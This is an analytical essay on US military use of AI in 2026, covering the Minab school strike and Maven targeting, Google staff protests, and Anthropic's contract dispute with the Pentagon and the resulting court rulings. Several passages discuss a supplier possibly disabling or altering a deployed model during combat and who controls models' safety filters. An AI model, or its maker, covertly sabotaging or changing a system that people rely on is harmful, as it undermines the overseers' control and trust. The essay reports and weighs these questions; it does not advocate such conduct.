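Campaigners want firmer limits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, argued in Tech Policy Press for binding national and international rules. These would require clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, legal and ethical review before deployment, proof that a system is reliable, and strict limits on where and when forces may use it. The targeting requirement would apply to systems like Maven, which a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover,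 if governments wrote it to include decision-support software.

Chatham House thinks a binding international framework is unlikely soon. It has more hope that armed forces will write their own rules, because hitting the wrong target doesn't help them either. That is true, but armies have always had this reason to be careful, and they must weigh it against the advantage of striking first.

### The school in Minab

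On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base in Minab, southern Iran. Iran said the strike killed at least 168 people. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

President Trump's administration first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. The New York Times then reported, citing US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The UN mission also attributed the strike to the US and saw grounds to believe it was a war crime. In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The evidence for American responsibility is therefore about as strong as it can be without an admission.

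AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In late March Chatham House wrote that nobody had confirmed whether AI played any role. The main evidence came in September from a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in a Pentagon review. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, as Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline, from a partisan newsletter, overstates AI's role, since the officials named it as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not published the review. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, also lists Maven alongside the old data and images.

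Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He left the Army in 2011 and was giving his opinion, not reporting a finding.

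Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That is compatible with everything Bloomberg reported, because software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if an old record shows a military building there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

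The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing what it knows. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July CNN reported that the department had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). That month members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

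Even on Bloomberg's account, analysts working without AI might not have spared the school, because they too could have trusted an old record. The more specific charge is that the military relied on Maven for work that used to take analysts hours, and during those hours someone might have looked at a newer picture, though it is unknown whether anyone would have.

The Minab strike is better evidence about human approval than about AI. If Cooper is right that a human always makes the final decision, then a human approved this strike. That approval is the Pentagon's main assurance, but it is only a step in the procedure, and here it did not protect the children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a similar view from a Ukrainian drone developer, who said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

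This case is also difficult for Dear. Under his rule the commander answers for what goes wrong, yet nine months later the public did not know who had approved the target or on what information. Dear could fairly reply that this is a failure to apply the law, and that a new treaty would depend on the same governments to enforce it. But existing law can hardly be called "more than sufficient" in practice if nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it has been applied.

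### Whether AI targeting saves civilians

Comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, for similar targets, would answer O'Donnell's other question, but nobody has published that comparison. Neither a single terrible strike nor a claim that a system is precise can substitute for it.

If AI lets an air force hit twice as many targets in the same war, it must halve the civilian deaths per strike just to keep the total the same. If it cuts them by only a third, more civilians die overall even though each strike is safer. O'Donnell makes this point about Afghanistan, and it means that even very good evidence of greater accuracy would not show that AI saves lives.

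The calculation can also favour using AI. A faster opening might shorten a war, and some of the targets hit on the first day would otherwise have been hit on the tenth. AI might also catch errors that tired analysts miss. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. More AI may be a reasonable response to over-reliance on AI, because a program that compares an old target list with recent satellite images does a different job from one that proposes targets. It could give a human reviewer the separate information they need if it draws on different data from Maven and officers have time to act on its warnings.

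### The workers who objected

In April 2026, more than 560 Google employees signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Staff at Google DeepMind organised the letter, and more than 18 senior employees signed it. About a third of the signatories withheld their names. The Financial Times reported this in *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, which the Irish Times reprinted.

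Their reasoning went further than Guyer's call for public scrutiny. They wrote that rejecting all classified work was the only way to keep Google clear of harmful uses, because otherwise "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". On a classified network, they argued, even the supplier may be unable to scrutinise how its AI is used.

Three days later the FT ran "In praise of tech troublemakers". QOSHE lists it without an author or the FT View label, so it was not an editorial. According to its summary line, workers "feel a responsibility to prevent AI's most dangerous uses" as chief executives refuse constraints.

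A fuller version of the argument appears on index.vn, in an unsigned summary that closely matches the FT article but does not name it. The summary responds to a view common among Silicon Valley's enthusiasts for faster development, that a company unwilling to see its product used for national security should never have sold it to the government. It says this objection would carry more weight if the Pentagon were willing to learn from its mistakes, and the delayed Minab inquiry suggests it is not. The summary argues that workers should not make policy alone, since company boards remain responsible for principles and trade-offs. But workers know the weaknesses of what they build, so executives should persuade them instead of suppressing the debate. Workers who speak up risk losing their jobs, as in 2024, when Google dismissed 50 employees after protests over its sale of cloud services to Israel.

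There are good reasons to listen to these workers, but they have little power. Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military (Fortune, 2026). If the letter is right about classified networks, employees lose most of their advantage over the public once the model is installed there. They may understand how it fails, but they will not see what officers ask it to do. Their best chance to set limits is therefore before the company signs a deal.

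## Who decides how the military may use AI: Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic fought to keep limits in its existing contract with the military. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, at first through Palantir. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out the company's two red lines, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

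In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider rollout of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the company. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

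Much of this is known because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Three answers to the question

The Pentagon's position is that the elected government and the law set the limits on the armed forces, and a supplier should not add more. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said that no company would "dictate the terms" of the department's operational decisions (Fortune, 2026). The position also reflects a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case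 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think-tank, arguing that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons mainly because, he said, Anthropic's own training and testing showed that it was not yet reliable enough to do the job safely. He also refused to allow its use for surveillance, arguing that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

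The reliability argument is easier to accept from a company, since a manufacturer usually knows how its product fails. The surveillance argument is harder to accept because a private firm has to judge that the law is inadequate and act on that judgement. The partners at Andreessen Horowitz who criticised Amodei for dictating to an elected government had a point. But declining to sell something gives a company much less power than a veto would, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

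Others would leave the decision to legislatures. Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, which wants binding national rules on AI in targeting, are close to this view. A company's red line covers only that company's product, and the Pentagon can get around it by changing supplier. An "any lawful use" clause rules out only what the law already prohibits. A statute would bind every lab and the Pentagon, and voters could vote out the legislators who wrote it.

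Legislatures are slow. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Until Congress acts, someone else has to set the terms for how the military may use AI, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over who that should be.

### The ultimatum

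Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account by the company's head of policy that the government did not dispute. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of the supplier's products in defence work.

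The FT reported this second threat in February. The act is a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of their other business. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He never did so, and no court has had to decide whether the law allows this.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to have in military systems and the other that it is too valuable to do without. Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government. The threats make more sense if both were meant to pressure Anthropic to sign.

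Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for routine office work.

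### "Analysis of bulk acquired data"

Both sides published broad slogans, but by the last day their disagreement had narrowed to a few words, according to a memo that Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff on 27 February. The Information, a technology news site, revealed the memo on 4 March, and the FT drew on it the next day.

Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said the phrase "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about".

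Phone apps collect their users' locations and sell them to data brokers, who sell them to anyone willing to pay. The records may not include names, but where a phone spends its nights and days is soon enough to identify its owner. Suppose an agency buys a year of such records for a whole city, along with browsing histories from another broker. It could then ask a model for a list of everyone who attended a particular protest, with their employers, their friends and what they had been reading. Analysts could always do this for a few people, but a model could do it for millions, which is the danger Amodei described in his public statement, as Fortune (2026) reported.

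Each purchase in that example may be lawful. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered location data it bought.

This is why Parnell's assurance did not settle the matter. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* repeated his statement that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He may have been sincere, but if the department does not count analysing purchased data as illegal surveillance, a promise to obey the law does not rule it out.

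Other reporting supports parts of Amodei's memo, which needs corroboration because he was an angry party to the dispute. The Decoder, a technology site, relayed a New York Times report that Michael had pushed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including people's locations. The New York Times also reported that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the main foreign-surveillance law, but not on commercial data. The same Decoder article cites the Atlantic's report that the Pentagon made a late offer to remove phrases like "as appropriate" that had weakened earlier drafts. There is therefore good evidence that bulk data was the sticking point, but only Amodei's word that deleting one phrase would have saved the whole contract.

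### The FT's report of 5 March

On 5 March the FT reported that Amodei and Michael were talking again. Butts summarised the story for CNBC in *Anthropic and the Pentagon are back at the negotiating table, FT reports*. It described a "last-ditch effort" to agree terms and cited anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter. Bloomberg Law published a similar report that day, *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026).

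The court record supports the FT's reporting. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. If anything, Michael seemed to think a deal was closer than the phrase "last-ditch" suggests.

The record also shows that, two days before that email, Michael had signed the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. The public could not have known this on 5 March. In the memorandum, he called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on the same day as Michael's friendly email. Lin found the memorandum and the email "difficult to square".

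An innocent explanation is that the department prepared a penalty while its negotiator kept trying for a deal, which is fairly common in bargaining. But that doesn't help the Pentagon's legal case, because a company that might sabotage military software doesn't become safe by agreeing to a contract clause. The emails in Lin's account stop on 4 March, so they confirm that talks had resumed but not that they were still going when the FT published.

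### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. The next day, the company published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The wording is more complicated than Altman's claim that the department had accepted OpenAI's red lines.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the language Anthropic had refused. It also sets limits, but most refer back to existing law. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons, this is a much weaker promise than a flat refusal. If the department relaxed its policy, the limit might relax too. OpenAI says the limit would stay the same because the contract refers to the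 rules as they stand today. However, in the wording OpenAI published, only the weapons directive carries a version date.

OpenAI got better terms on surveillance. The first version of its agreement barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the two sides added language forbidding "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data. Anthropic's talks had failed three days earlier over this kind of purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's service without a new agreement.

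The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" still leave a gap in OpenAI's contract. A search aimed at foreigners might not breach it even if the search accidentally collected information on thousands of Americans. One of Anthropic's stated fears was that a model might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

OpenAI argues, with good reason, that its protections are easier to enforce. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI operates and can update, with its own security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic's red lines were contract terms, and Lin found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the military asked Claude to do. But OpenAI overstates its case when it says that cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons. Cloud-only deployment keeps the model off the weapon itself, but a model in a data centre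 could still choose targets and send them over a network. Amodei's memo called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", which is also an overstatement, because a filter that blocks a request gives more protection than a clause that nobody can check.

This makes the Pentagon's decision to punish Anthropic rather than OpenAI look odd. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. On the undisputed evidence, Anthropic could do neither once the military had installed the model. OpenAI had publicly kept "full discretion" over a safety system that runs while soldiers use its model but, unlike Anthropic, had accepted the clause.

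OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. It also said Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. Google accepted a similar clause in April.

### The rift with Silicon Valley

Later in March the FT reported that the designation had broken a truce between the Trump administration and the technology industry. Technology companies had mostly kept quiet about tariffs, visas and antitrust suits because they expected Trump to clear the way for American AI. After the designation, Microsoft and trade associations representing Apple, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI wrote to the president or asked the courts to side with Anthropic. El Cronista reprinted the article in Spanish.

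The FT's most telling source was Dean Ball, who had drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan and called the designation the most damaging policy decision he had ever seen. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank close to the "tech right", helped organise a brief against the government. Its general counsel said AI could hardly grow as an industry if the state could use its power to "kill" a company.

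Not all of them endorsed Anthropic's red lines. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, another think-tank, told the FT that the industry still disagreed a great deal about who should control AI in weapons and surveillance. It did agree that the retaliation was excessive. One signatory of a brief said the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract. Many companies could accept the Pentagon's view of who should decide how the military uses AI and still fear becoming the next target.

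The FT also reported that Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, thought the Pentagon should have been tougher, and that the investor Keith Rabois called Anthropic a "fraud". It described such dissenters as a minority, and the court docket supports this. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen outside briefs for Anthropic, from groups including retired judges, former military leaders and Catholic theologians, and one for the government, by Thayer.

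An investor told the FT that the fight had not hurt Anthropic's business, and that annualised revenue had risen from $9bn at the end of 2025 to $19bn in early March. The investor had a stake in the company, and the March figure came only days after the designation, too soon to show much effect. Meanwhile, Anthropic was telling the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

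### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and each went to a different court. On 9 March the company sued in both.

Lin's case concerned a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a military system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that the remaining issue was "trust", and the government's reasons for distrust included Anthropic's statements to the press. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

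Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one indefinitely.

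The rulings are compatible on the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they conflict on free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

The record partly supports each account. Hegseth's threat of 24 February depended entirely on whether Anthropic signed, which favours Katsas. But Michael's memorandum, the main justification for the designation, states that the risk rose when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. That reasoning seems to be at least partly about speech.

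The majority's reading of "manipulate" is more troubling, because every frontier lab shapes its models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the word meant deceptive and subversive acts, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

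For now the Pentagon may bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Hegseth's wider order against all business with Anthropic has no legal basis unless a higher court restores it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin also give the judges reasons to rehear the case.

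### The Pentagon's move off Claude

The Pentagon began removing Anthropic's products without waiting for the courts. In early March its chief information officer gave components 180 days, until the start of September, to remove them. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to finishing. Its technology chief said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by then, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved Maven's intelligence analysis to other models. The Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre carried the story as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

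Replacing Claude took about seven months, and US forces were using it in a war during that time. Hegseth was right that he had other vendors, but he still needed Anthropic for half a year after calling it a threat. Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using its new model, Mythos, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss the model.

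The administration has since tried to prevent another such dispute. Constantin reports that in June President Trump issued a memo forbidding suppliers to switch off, weaken or alter a model that soldiers rely on unless the government approves first. It addresses the fear in Michael's memorandum more directly than the designation did, and it applies to every supplier. It could also restrict OpenAI, whose main safeguard is a set of filters the company says it can update at its own discretion. Neither the memo nor the court rulings settled whether the military may use a model to analyse data it has bought about Americans. A contract clause governs that use of OpenAI's models, and the Pentagon and the company can amend it without asking Congress.
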